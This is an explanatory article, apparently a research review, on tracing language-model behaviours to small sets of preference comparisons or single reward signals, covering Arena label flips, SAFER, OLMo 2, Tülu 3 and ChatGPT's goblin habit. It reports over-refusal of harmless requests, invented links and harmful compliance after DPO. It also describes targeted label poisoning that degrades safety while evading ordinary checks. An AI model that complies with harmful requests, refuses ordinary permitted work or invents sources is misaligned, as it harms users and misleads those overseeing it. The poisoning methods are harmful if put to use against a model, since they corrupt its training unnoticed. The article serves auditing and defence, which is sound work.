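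For each comparison, Movva and colleagues convert both responses to numerical summaries and subtract one from the other. The autoencoder describes this difference using about four of 32 possible features. They then show a language model five comparisons in which a feature is strong, and the model generates a short description, such as "uses emojis". They keep the description only if it correctly predicts the feature's strength in other comparisons. Finally, they use logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

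Refusing the user's request had the largest effect in the Chatbot Arena votes, lowering a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the comparisons where this feature was strongest and found that users had mostly voted for harmful answers over appropriate refusals. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets therefore trains on contradictory labels, and the resulting behaviour could depend on how much of each dataset is in the mix.

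Movva and colleagues then reversed the labels of up to 1,000 Arena comparisons in which the refusal feature was strongest, and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the altered data. They tested it on the safety section of RewardBench 2, where a model has to score the correct response above three others, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. Accuracy rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2% with 1,000 reversed, a gain of about 37 percentage points, which they report as 37%. Performance on the rest of the benchmark didn't change noticeably.

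Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe each item in that safety section as one response that refuses and three that comply, so a reward model that always scored refusals highest would get 100%, even if it also preferred to refuse harmless requests. The original 8.9% shows a clear bias against refusing, and reversing 1,000 labels removed much of it. But the test can't distinguish better judgement about harmful requests from a general increase in the reward for refusing. Even after the change, the model scored far below the best reward models that Malik and colleagues tested, several of which exceeded 96%.

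The two Arena releases that Movva and colleagues used held roughly 240,000 votes before filtering, and the refusal feature was active in 16% of the comparisons that remained. If 100,000 remained, about 16,000 involved a refusal, and Movva and colleagues reversed 1,000 of those, or about a sixteenth. This is good evidence that changing a small share of labels is enough to change a reward model. We can infer little from it about support size, because they reversed the comparisons instead of removing them. Deleting the same 1,000 would have left perhaps 15,000 others that might still have taught the model to avoid refusals.

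The same 1,000 reversals also raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's leaderboard score by 112 Elo points, equivalent to going from a 50% to a 66% chance of beating the same opponent. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points. These shifts are much larger than the gap in the near-tie that two votes decided, and they came from removing a systematic preference in the votes.

Methods like this are likely to miss behaviours that rest on only a few comparisons. With only 32 features for a whole dataset, three comparisons about mushrooms would never get their own feature. Even a narrow feature on the Arena list, about ignoring instructions to answer with a single word, was active in 1% of comparisons, and its effect on votes wasn't statistically significant. Across the datasets, the features achieved on average 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. Some of the other 33% may come from preferences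 too rare or too complicated for a short list, and behaviours with small support sets would be among the rare ones.

The descriptions could still help once an auditor suspects that mushroom refusals are unusual. A feature such as general caution would show which other comparisons might teach the same behaviour. Removing only the mushroom comparisons, and then all comparisons with the caution feature, would show whether the behaviour depended on those few comparisons or on a broader pattern.

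### Safety features inside the reward model

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) also use sparse autoencoders, but apply them to the internal activity of a trained reward model instead of the text of the responses. They started with about 102,000 comparisons from two public safety datasets and trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Of 16,384 features, they kept 32 that GPT-4o judged strongly related to safety, such as one for refusing to give illegal guidance. They used these features to estimate how much each comparison matters for safety.

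They then made small changes to the data to see how much a small share of comparisons could damage or improve the reward model. The table shows accuracy on the safety section of the first RewardBench.

| Change to the comparisons | 1B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| Targeted change to 0.5% | 83.1% | 86.9% |
| Targeted change to 5% | 71.8% | 75.1% |
| Random change to 5% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
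| Targeted removal of 4% | 94.2% | 96.5% |
| Random removal of 4% | 93.0% | 94.3% |

About 510 targeted comparisons lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 9 points, while the same number chosen at random did no harm. Accuracy on ordinary chat stayed about the same in the targeted runs, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the damage. Raising the targeted share from 0.5% to 5% lowered accuracy by another 11 points but took about 4,600 more comparisons, so the first 510 had roughly seven times as much effect per comparison as the later ones.

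The evidence for improvement is weaker. Removing the 4% of comparisons that Shi and colleagues identified as least helpful for safety raised the smaller model's accuracy by 1.9 points. They also tried 13 variants of their method, changing, for example, the number of features or the layer they came from. When these variants removed 4% of the comparisons, accuracy ranged from 90.3% to 93.9% and averaged 92.7%, hardly above the 92.3% with no removal. The damage was more consistent, with accuracy falling to 91.1% or lower in all 12 variants that changed 0.5% of the comparisons.

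This asymmetry makes sense if most of the original labels were right, since there were few wrong ones to remove and a changed label does more damage than a missing one. For the same reason, the 510 comparisons aren't a support set. These models seem to have learned safety from many overlapping comparisons, since removing a random 10% of the data, about 10,200 comparisons, lowered accuracy by only about a point.

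*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on how many added comparisons suffice to produce a chosen behaviour. The bounds differ between DPO and training through a reward model.

### Biases that no small set supports

Some of the best-known faults of reward models rest on a large share of the training comparisons. Wang and colleagues cite work by Singhal and colleagues, which found that the longer response was preferred 56% to 63% of the time across open preference datasets, and that reward models turned this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and reward. If length is treated as a simple majority, as the compliments were, balancing a 56% majority would mean removing 12% of the comparisons, or 12,000 out of 100,000. Length bias is therefore useful for testing attribution methods, but it is a poor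 model of behaviour that rests on only a few comparisons.

A broad bias can also come from very small shifts in the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers labellers whose temporary state changes some of their choices. If a share $f$ of the labels comes from people in that state, and the state raises their chance of choosing a certain kind of response by $\delta$, the average preference moves by $f\delta$. In the paper's example, the preference goes from 50% to 53%. No single label looks wrong, and restoring the balance in 1,000 such comparisons would require removing 60. The reward gap would be only $\ln(0.53/0.47)$, or 0.12. But with a drift penalty of $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that writes both kinds equally often, the tuned model would produce the favoured kind 77% of the time.

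An auditor who looks for a few bad comparisons in a case like this will keep finding slightly suspicious ones but not the cause. Comparing labellers with each other, or the same labeller at different times, would be more useful. Min and colleagues simulated a similar case, with a labeller who wrongly prioritised qualities such as correctness and brevity in all 8,218 comparisons. They used influence scores from an expert's 432 comparisons to adjust the labeller's priorities rather than to pick out individual mistakes. Agreement with the expert, initially about 73%, rose by 15.8%.

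Other faults may have no support set in the preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models from the Llama and Gemma families on the same comparisons, then compared how they scored one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The families differed in how much they favoured words about agency (individual achievement and control) over words about communion (bonds with other people). More comparisons narrowed the gap, and the choice of dataset made little difference. Another pair of reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method may have helped preserve it. An auditor should therefore first check whether a reward model built on a different language model has the same fault.

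### From the reward model to the language model

The experiments of Min, Movva and Shi and their colleagues all stopped at the reward model. A developer cares more about the language model trained on its scores, and a few comparisons may affect that model more or less than they affect the reward model.

One reason is that the second stage can only strengthen answers that the language model already writes. Suppose the three mushroom comparisons give refusals a reward advantage of 5, and $\beta=1$. If the reference model refuses 1% of mushroom questions, the formula for the best model under the drift penalty predicts that the tuned model will refuse 60%. If the reference model refuses one question in 100,000, the tuned model will refuse only 0.15%. The same three comparisons therefore change the refusal rate greatly in the first case and barely at all in the second, although an accuracy test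 on the reward model would give identical results. In practice, the reward also has no effect unless the developer's prompts for reinforcement learning include something close enough to mushrooms.

The tuned model may also move away from the responses that people labelled. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a two-dimensional toy problem. The reward model starts out accurate on the initial model's outputs, but it becomes less accurate as training changes the tuned model, and the true reward first rises and then declines. Updating the reward model during training, with more weight on the kind of output the tuned model was then producing, fixed the problem in this simple setting. In an audit, the comparisons with the most influence on a fixed validation set may therefore differ from those that matter for the tuned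 model's answers.

According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a reward model's accuracy at ranking responses often correlates poorly with the quality of the language model trained with it, because some wrong rankings are harmless and others even help training. Measures that accounted for this usually predicted quality better, but the correlation could still be weak. A gain from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test therefore doesn't show how much a chatbot's refusal rate would change.

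A modest flaw in the reward can have serious effects. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) discusses an experiment in which a model tuned on human preferences learned to be convincing, so people's ratings of its answers rose by 9.4 points while a measure of the answers' true quality fell by 1.8. The paper argues that an imperfect reward can shift a model to an entirely different style of behaviour. A few influential comparisons could therefore affect behaviour much more than their influence on the reward would suggest.

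Malik and colleagues found that a language model could turn out considerably worse if its reward model came from a different model family, even when that reward model did well on their benchmark. We might therefore learn little about the chatbot from a support set found with a convenient reward model from another family.

A full leave-k-out test would train reward models with and without the suspect comparisons and then tune a language model on each. The tuning adds a second source of random variation and takes more compute than training the reward model. Best-of-N sampling is a faster first check that needs no further training of the language model, which writes several answers from which the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with results from this method. If a chatbot refuses 5% of mushroom questions and the reward model always scores refusals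 highest, picking the best of 16 answers yields a refusal 56% of the time. If the reward model is retrained without the three comparisons and its scores no longer depend on whether an answer is a refusal, the rate goes back to 5%. An auditor could screen many shortlists this way and save the full tuning runs for the few that produce a clear change. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, so the removal test applies to that model from the start.

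## Harmful compliance in OLMo 2 and the data behind it

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri applied the removal test to OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The model was trained with DPO on a full-size dataset of 378,000 comparisons, and afterwards it complied with some harmful requests that it had refused before. Removing 30,000 of the comparisons cut these harmful responses by 63%. Nobody had planted the behaviour, so the case is more realistic than experiments with deliberately flipped labels.

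Ai2 published two versions of the model, one after supervised fine-tuning (SFT, training on example answers) and one after the DPO training that followed. Both versions refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the SFT model still refused every time, but the DPO model complied in 95 of 100 attempts.

To measure the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri took 120 prompts of this form from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They searched for prompts with an added instruction about length, tone or format, and used GPT-5-mini to judge whether the underlying request was harmful. They then generated 100 responses to each prompt from each model and used GPT-5-mini to judge whether the responses were harmful. The share of harmful responses rose sharply after DPO, but only when the prompt included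 the added instruction, so a safety test made up of plain harmful requests would have missed the change. The rise was larger in OLMo 2 32B.

### Matching comparisons to the behaviour

The method uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. It averages a layer's activations over all the tokens of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ to get one vector, $\bar a(x,y)$. All the activations come from the SFT model, which hasn't yet trained on any comparisons.

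Xiao and Aranguri first needed clean examples of the behaviour. They had the language model Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests, and added one to three formatting instructions to each. They kept a request only if the DPO model gave harmful responses with the instructions but not without them, and the SFT model gave none either way. Only 150 requests passed. The behaviour vector is the average difference between the two models' responses to them:

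$$b=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{j=1}^{150}\Big[\bar a(x_j,y_j^{\text{DPO}})-\bar a(x_j,y_j^{\text{SFT}})\Big]$$

Each comparison in the training data gets a vector of its own, the winner's activations minus the loser's, and its score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors:

$$d_i=\bar a(x_i,y_{w,i})-\bar a(x_i,y_{l,i}),\qquad s_i=\frac{b\cdot d_i}{\lVert b\rVert\,\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. A high score means the winner differs from the loser in much the same way as the DPO model's responses differ from the SFT model's.

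As a check, they added $b$ to the SFT model's activations while it was writing. The model then complied with many more harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but its answers to plain harmful requests hardly changed.

In the five highest-scoring comparisons, which scored 0.57 to 0.59, the winning response complied and the losing one refused. One prompt asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and others asked for sexually explicit comic stories. In the five lowest-scoring comparisons, the winning response refused. One of these refused to write a sarcastic critique of a children's TV show.

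These scores don't contain the factor $1-\sigma(m)$, so the three mushroom comparisons would keep their full scores however well the tuned model had learned them, which is a clear advantage for finding thin support. But subtracting the loser from the winner removes much of what the two responses have in common, probably including most of their subject matter. This leaves mainly the difference between refusing and answering. Thousands of comparisons on other subjects share that difference, so the three could score highly and still rank far down the list.

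### Removing, swapping and retraining

Xiao and Aranguri compared this ranking with two others. The first used GPT-5-mini to rate the toxicity of every response, then ranked comparisons by how much more toxic the winner was than the loser. The second adapted LESS, the gradient method from the earlier tests, to DPO, and checked each comparison's gradient against those of 150 pairs with the harmful response marked as the winner. For each ranking, they removed the top comparisons from the training data and repeated DPO from the SFT model, with random removals as a control.

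| Change to the data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Top 30,000 by activation score removed | 63% |
| Labels of the same 30,000 swapped | 78% |
| All comparisons involving four source models removed | 84% |

Removing the 30,000 comparisons had no noticeable effect on mathematics or instruction-following. Swapping their labels slightly lowered mathematics scores, and both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

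The activation ranking gave the largest reduction overall, but the toxicity judge and LESS did better at the smallest removal size. When only a few comparisons support a behaviour, the top of the ranking matters most, so the study gives no reason to prefer activation scores for finding them. Even the smallest removal described was 3,000 comparisons, a thousand times the size of the mushroom set.

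Scoring the full dataset with activations took about 12 hours on an H100 chip and cost about $30. LESS took 128 hours and cost about $320, and the toxicity judge cost $500. The $30 doesn't include finding the 150 example requests. That step sampled 100 responses to each of 8,000 requests from each of two models, with and without instructions, and GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million responses. This is over four times as many as the toxicity judge processed. At the same price per response, scoring them would cost about $2,100, although they may have been shorter. LESS used the same 150 requests, while the toxicity judge needed none. The judge may therefore be the cheapest of the three for a single behaviour that is easy to describe.

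### Does the behaviour have broad support?

The 30,000 comparisons are 7.9% of the data. If the behaviour is considered gone once harmful responses have fallen by half, these comparisons are a support set, and the support size is at most 30,000. If harmful responses must fall by 90%, the comparisons are not a support set, and none of the three changes in the table ended the behaviour.

Over a third of the behaviour survived the removal of the 30,000 comparisons that most strongly favoured complying, which suggests that it rests on many comparisons. A narrow majority for complying over refusing is also unlikely, because removing that many comparisons from one side would have reversed it.

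Even so, a small support set could exist. The failed removal rules out smaller sets within the 30,000 comparisons, as long as none of those removed discouraged the behaviour. But the other 348,000 have not been tested, and they could include the decisive comparisons if those don't resemble the behaviour.

This could plausibly have happened in OLMo 2. The model complied only when the prompt included a formatting instruction, so a few comparisons with harmless prompts may have taught it to prioritise such instructions over everything else. Both responses in those comparisons would be harmless, so the difference between them would hardly resemble $b$ and the comparisons would get middling scores. Xiao and Aranguri tried a second version of the judge that also rated instruction-following, and it worked no better. But its prompt required a neutral score whenever the request wasn't harmful, so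 it would have missed these comparisons too. Removing the comparisons whose prompts contain a word limit or similar instruction would be a simple test of this explanation.

A behaviour can also survive the removal of many examples even when a few would be enough to create it. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model then gave harmful answers to 45% of a set of mostly unrelated questions. Removing the 1,180 most influential examples lowered this only to 40%, averaged over 12 training runs. Yet training on a random 5% of the examples, about 295, produced at least as many harmful answers as training on all of them. This is the same kind of redundancy as in the six interchangeable comparisons, on a much larger scale.

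Rosser and Lee used several standard attribution methods to filter an OLMo model's supervised fine-tuning data. The filtering had little effect on most of the broad behaviours they targeted, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid.

### Support counted by source

The responses in OLMo 2's preference data came from 20 language models. Several models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The best answer became the winner, and a random one of the others became the loser. Xiao and Aranguri measured the share of each model's winning responses that fell in the top 3,000 of a ranking. They then dropped every comparison with a response from any of the four models with the highest shares.

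Each of the four rankings gave a different set of four models to drop. The most effective set came from a variant of the activation score that scores each comparison by its closest match among the 150 example requests, instead of by its similarity to their average. Dropping those four models produced the 84% reduction, so most of the behaviour seems to depend on a few sources.

But dropping four sources also removes a lot of data. If all 20 models had contributed equally and the pairings were random, about 37% of the comparisons, or around 139,000, would involve at least one of the four. That is over four times as many as the 30,000 removed earlier. Dropping four randomly chosen models would show how much of the reduction came from these particular four. This control is especially important because the rankings disagreed about which models to drop.

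Counting sources instead of comparisons makes it feasible to test every small set. With 20 sources, there are 20 single sources, 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, so 1,350 training runs would be enough to test whether removing three or fewer could end the behaviour. Repeating runs to account for training variation would multiply that number, but it would still be far more manageable than trillions of sets of comparisons.

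Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, explain how a single choice of source can affect an entire dataset. They study a cheap way of making preference data, in which two models answer every prompt and the larger model's response always wins. Suppose a stylistic feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the larger model's responses and $p_r$ of the smaller one's, independently for each response. Someone who saw only that feature could pick the winner with accuracy

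$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, the accuracy is 75%, and collecting more data from the same two models doesn't reduce it. Of 100,000 comparisons, 56,000 would have bullet points only in the winning response and 6,000 only in the losing one. All of this support comes from one decision about which models to use as sources. Removing 50,000 comparisons would balance the two counts, but so would replacing one of the models with one that uses bullet points as often as the other.

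A bias can also be invisible in the average over the whole dataset. If the larger model uses more bullet points for mathematics and fewer for advice, the two differences may cancel, but a language model can still learn each of them.

Curci and colleagues took a preference dataset made for OLMo 2 1B and regenerated its responses with single pairs of models. Training on the original data, which used many models and a judge, raised the average benchmark score by 4.8 points. Training on data from single pairs lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Using more source models, still without a judge, closed part of the gap for most of the models they trained. These results measure general performance, so they don't establish how many sources a particular behaviour such as harmful compliance needs.

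### Influence on a concept

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, also describe behaviours as directions in a model's activations, but they keep the influence function. An ordinary influence score measures the effect on a particular piece of text, so training items may rank highly just because they share words with it. Concept Influence instead measures the effect on how strongly the activations point in a chosen direction $v$, such as one associated with "evil" answers:

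$$I_v(z)=\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a(x_{\text{test}})\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z,\theta)$$

They then simplify this in two steps. They replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, and they ignore how the parameters link the activations on the test prompt to those on the training item. What remains is approximately

$$v\cdot\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

where $y$ is the answer in the training data and $y'$ is the model's own answer to the same prompt. Xiao and Aranguri's score has the same form, with the losing response in place of $y'$ and the vectors scaled to equal length. The derivation therefore gives their method some theoretical support, but it also shows that the score leaves out the resistance of other training items, which mattered a great deal in the GPT-2 tests.

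Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless. They removed the highest-ranked items, retrained, and had a language model rate how evil or sycophantic the answers were. For evil answers from Qwen, Concept Influence worked better on all four datasets than ordinary influence functions and both approximations that need less compute. For sycophancy, the formula above did best on opinions and medical advice.

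The simplest approximation also drops $y'$ and measures only how strongly each training answer points along $v$. Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence, which also has to compute the Hessian. The approximation worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, but on the faulty mathematics it sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. A wrong sum looks nothing like an evil answer, even if training on many wrong sums makes a model more evil. A search for harmful compliance could miss comparisons about word limits in the same way.

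Training on only the most influential 10% to 20% of a dataset could make Qwen more evil than training on all of it. For a dataset of insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report that Qwen's evil score rose from about 1% to about 10%. This again suggests that a small part of the data can be enough to produce the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the behaviour depends on that part.

They also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a set of human-written conversations, 2% to 3% of which are toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on just the 5% that the simplest approximation rated safest gave the same instruction-following score but an evil score of 0.8. All of these experiments used example answers instead of comparisons, and none removed only a handful of items.

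### Behaviours that nobody has named

Xiao and Aranguri had to know about the harmful compliance before they could build their ranking. They also tried to find behaviours without knowing what to look for. They took random prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and computed the difference between the DPO and SFT models' responses to each. They then measured how similar these differences were to the vectors of a random sample of comparisons, and grouped prompts and comparisons with similar patterns of similarity.

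Some of the clusters were harmless, such as one for formatting and one for longer greetings. Two contained harmful requests that the SFT model refused and the DPO model answered. The winning responses in the comparisons complied in one of these clusters and refused in the other, so an auditor who looked only at the cluster with refusals would have expected DPO to make the model safer. Xiao and Aranguri don't claim that clustering alone would have revealed the role of formatting instructions.

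It would be even less likely to reveal the mushroom refusal. A sample of 5,000 of the 378,000 comparisons would have about a 4% chance of including any of the three, and the test prompts would also need to include a mushroom question. Scoring every comparison would ensure that the three were included, and using the prompts in the preference data as test prompts would supply the mushroom question, but three comparisons would still make a very small cluster.

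*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. They studied Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference comparisons for Ai2's later Olmo 3 models. Using sparse autoencoders, they grouped similar prompts and looked for features that were more common in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones. From these features they predicted, before any training, how DPO would change a model's answers to particular kinds of prompt. The predictions explained 58% of the variation in the changes they then observed, compared with 90% for features spread across the whole dataset.

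The groups of prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data, or around 260 comparisons. One group taught the model to add links to answers on sensitive topics, and nearly all of these links were invented. The strangest group, described in Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, contained requests for fan fiction about characters who relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. The preferred response was a detailed scene, and the rejected response was a polite refusal. After DPO, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. Ai2 (2026) points out that researchers already knew to test for harmful compliance, but nobody had thought to test for this behaviour.

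This promising candidate for a small support set failed the removal test. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out the fan fiction comparisons with a text search and retrained, and DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write questionable fan fiction. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the supervised fine-tuning data. The comparisons had apparently strengthened something the model had already learned, and other comparisons could do the same. Of the four prompt-specific behaviours they tried to prevent, only the invented links fell by a statistically significant amount. A small cluster in the preference data therefore isn't evidence of a small support size until someone has removed the cluster and retrained the model.

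Another way to find unnamed behaviours is to exaggerate the effect of training. Goodfire describes model diff amplification, which pushes a model's outputs further in the direction that training moved them. A response that normally appears once in a million samples can then appear in far fewer. This helps an auditor find rare responses to common prompts, but they would still have to ask about mushrooms to find the mushroom refusal, because it is a common response to a rare prompt.

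*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool called SURF that addresses the problem of rare prompts. The auditor only has to give it a general description of a failure, such as wrongly contradicting the user. SURF then combines attributes extracted from training prompts, has a language model write several hundred new prompts that fit them, and keeps the attributes that produce the worst failures for the next round. A search like this could reach an unusual subject such as mushrooms if that subject is among the attributes and the refusals count as failures.

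### The nearest published figures

No published study appears to report how many training comparisons any behaviour of a preference-tuned language model rests on. The closest evidence comes from Murray and colleagues, who traced odd behaviours of the open model Tülu 3 to its supervised fine-tuning data. Only 220 of the roughly 940,000 examples in that data concern the model's identity. Tülu 3 sometimes overgeneralised from these and stated that Ai2, its developer, had also made other companies' models.

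In another case they retrained models to test the cause. Tülu 3's training data included about 250 examples that corrected questions with false premises about inventions, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to reject true premises as well, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Models trained on fewer of these examples made the mistake less often, as did models also trained on correct answers to questions with true premises. The 250 examples are less than 0.03% of the data, but they weren't the only cause. They belong to a set of about 11,000 examples that teach the model to push back against users, and leaving out the whole set lowered the rate of false denials further.

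An even smaller set of examples may cause Tülu 3 to refuse harmless questions about the iPhone 13. Murray and colleagues searched the data for the phone's name and found several refusals to give its technical details. They don't report retraining without these examples. That retraining would need no influence scores, because the keyword search already found them, and a few training runs could show whether the support size is in single digits.

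## One reward signal and the spread of goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI also used a keyword search to trace ChatGPT's odd habit of using metaphors about goblins and other creatures, but the search led to a reward signal instead of a few training examples. A reward signal is a score that reinforcement learning trains a model to raise, and developers often combine several. According to *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave these metaphors high scores. The habit then appeared in conversations where nobody had chosen that personality.

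### From a word count to a reward signal

In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, which it didn't find alarming at the time. GPT-5.1 differed from its predecessor in many ways, any of which could have caused the increases.

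The first real clue came a few months later with GPT-5.4, when creature words became even more common. ChatGPT users could select a personality, which added a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation). The prompt for the Nerdy personality described a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as the rest.

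A general internet fashion should have affected all personalities more evenly. But the uneven split didn't show that training was responsible, because the Nerdy prompt itself encourages whimsical language, and people who choose that personality may ask more questions about fantasy games. The split also left a third of the mentions unexplained.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding tool, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward stood out because it favoured the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. Comparing answers to the same task removes differences in what users ask, but the answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured that. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same answer and scoring it again would isolate the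 word's effect.

OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it examined. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the words. If the words made no difference, 16 or more of 21 datasets would favour them about 1.3% of the time. Among 20 irrelevant signals, at least one would show a result at least this strong about 23% of the time. But the signal that stood out belonged to the personality that produced most of the goblins, which makes a coincidence much less likely.

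### An influence score for a reward signal

The comparison of scores is closely related to an influence function. Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum of several signals, and signal $j$ has score $r_j$ and weight $w_j$. Let $P$ be the probability that an answer to a given prompt contains "goblin". For the best model under the drift penalty,

$$\frac{d}{dw_j}\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r_j\mid\text{goblin}]-\mathbb{E}[r_j\mid\text{no goblin}]\Big)$$

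The bracket is the gap between the signal's average score for the model's answers that contain the word and its average score for those that don't. If the gap stays at 0.1 and $\beta = 0.1$, raising the signal's weight from 0 to 1 adds about 1 to the log-odds. A rare word then becomes about 2.7 times as common, which roughly matches the rise after GPT-5.1. A developer could estimate the gap for every signal from saved training outputs, without inverting a Hessian. OpenAI reports how often the gap was positive but not how large it was, so its figures don't show how much of the rise the Nerdy reward could explain.

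Leaving a single prompt or output out of the reinforcement learning would probably have changed nothing, because the same signal would still have rewarded goblins in all the others. The support size could therefore be very large when counted in training items but only 1 when counted in reward signals. Reward signals, like the source models behind OLMo 2's preference data, are few enough for a developer to leave out each one in turn.

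The reward signal could still rest on a few comparisons. Before OpenAI published its explanation, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of human raters had really liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their feedback, according to *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*. OpenAI doesn't say how it built the Nerdy reward. If it was a reward model trained on comparisons, Alexander could be right, and an auditor could use the methods for reward models to look for the raters' comparisons. If a language model scored the answers against written instructions instead, there may be no comparisons to find, and the habit might depend on one sentence in those instructions.

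### Goblins outside the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. The formula above treats each prompt separately, so it predicts no change when that prompt is absent. To see whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked how often the model used creature words during training, with and without the prompt. The frequency increased by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

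This is what we would expect if training changed parameters that all prompts share. Adding the same amount to the log-odds multiplies every small probability by about the same factor, so a rise from 0.8% to 1.6% under the Nerdy prompt would come with a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% elsewhere. But another cause that affected both conditions, such as a second reward signal that slightly favoured whimsical answers, could produce the same pattern. Training once without the Nerdy reward would distinguish the two explanations. OpenAI doesn't report this or any other leave-out retraining, and says only that the evidence suggests transfer.

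In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of transfer in small language models. They fine-tuned each model with a different system prompt on answers that all mentioned a goblin, then tested it with other prompts. The model trained with the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt mentioned goblins 62 percentage points more often with that line than with other prompts, so the habit stayed mostly with the prompt used in training.

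The result changed when the model had already learned the habit without any system prompt. The table shows the percentage of answers that mentioned a goblin, averaged over three choices of the specific prompt.

| Goblin training | Tested with the specific prompt | Tested with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With a specific prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then with a specific one | 72.8% | 68.0% |

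Once the model had the habit by default, further training under one prompt strengthened it under the others too. It therefore matters whether ChatGPT already mentioned goblins before the Nerdy reward. Ace Linguist (2026), a linguistics blog, found mentions of goblins and gremlins in its author's old chats and dated them to the release of GPT-4o. These are one person's chats, but OpenAI also accepts that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. If it did, the reward strengthened an existing habit, and leaving the reward out would have prevented the increase but not the first mentions of goblins.

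The experiment differs from OpenAI's training in two ways that could matter. Zhao and colleagues used example answers instead of reinforcement learning, and every example contained a goblin, whereas only some of ChatGPT's rewarded answers did. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a reward confined to one prompt must spread by itself, and to take seriously the reuse of ChatGPT's outputs as part of the explanation.

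Zhao and colleagues also tested whether they could stop the spread by penalising changes to the answers the model gives without a system prompt. Without the penalty, a version of Qwen3-4B trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" also mentioned them in 39.4% of answers under other prompts. With the penalty, this fell to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56% to 61%.

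### How one signal gained many supporting examples

OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewarded a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contained goblins. The model then wrote about goblins more often, and OpenAI used some of its outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other overused creatures, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

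A toy model shows how the loop can make a habit outlast its original cause. Let $h_t$ be the share of answers in which generation $t$ of a model shows the habit. The next generation learns a fraction $a$ of this from reused outputs, and the reward adds $b$:

$$h_{t+1}=a\,h_t+b$$

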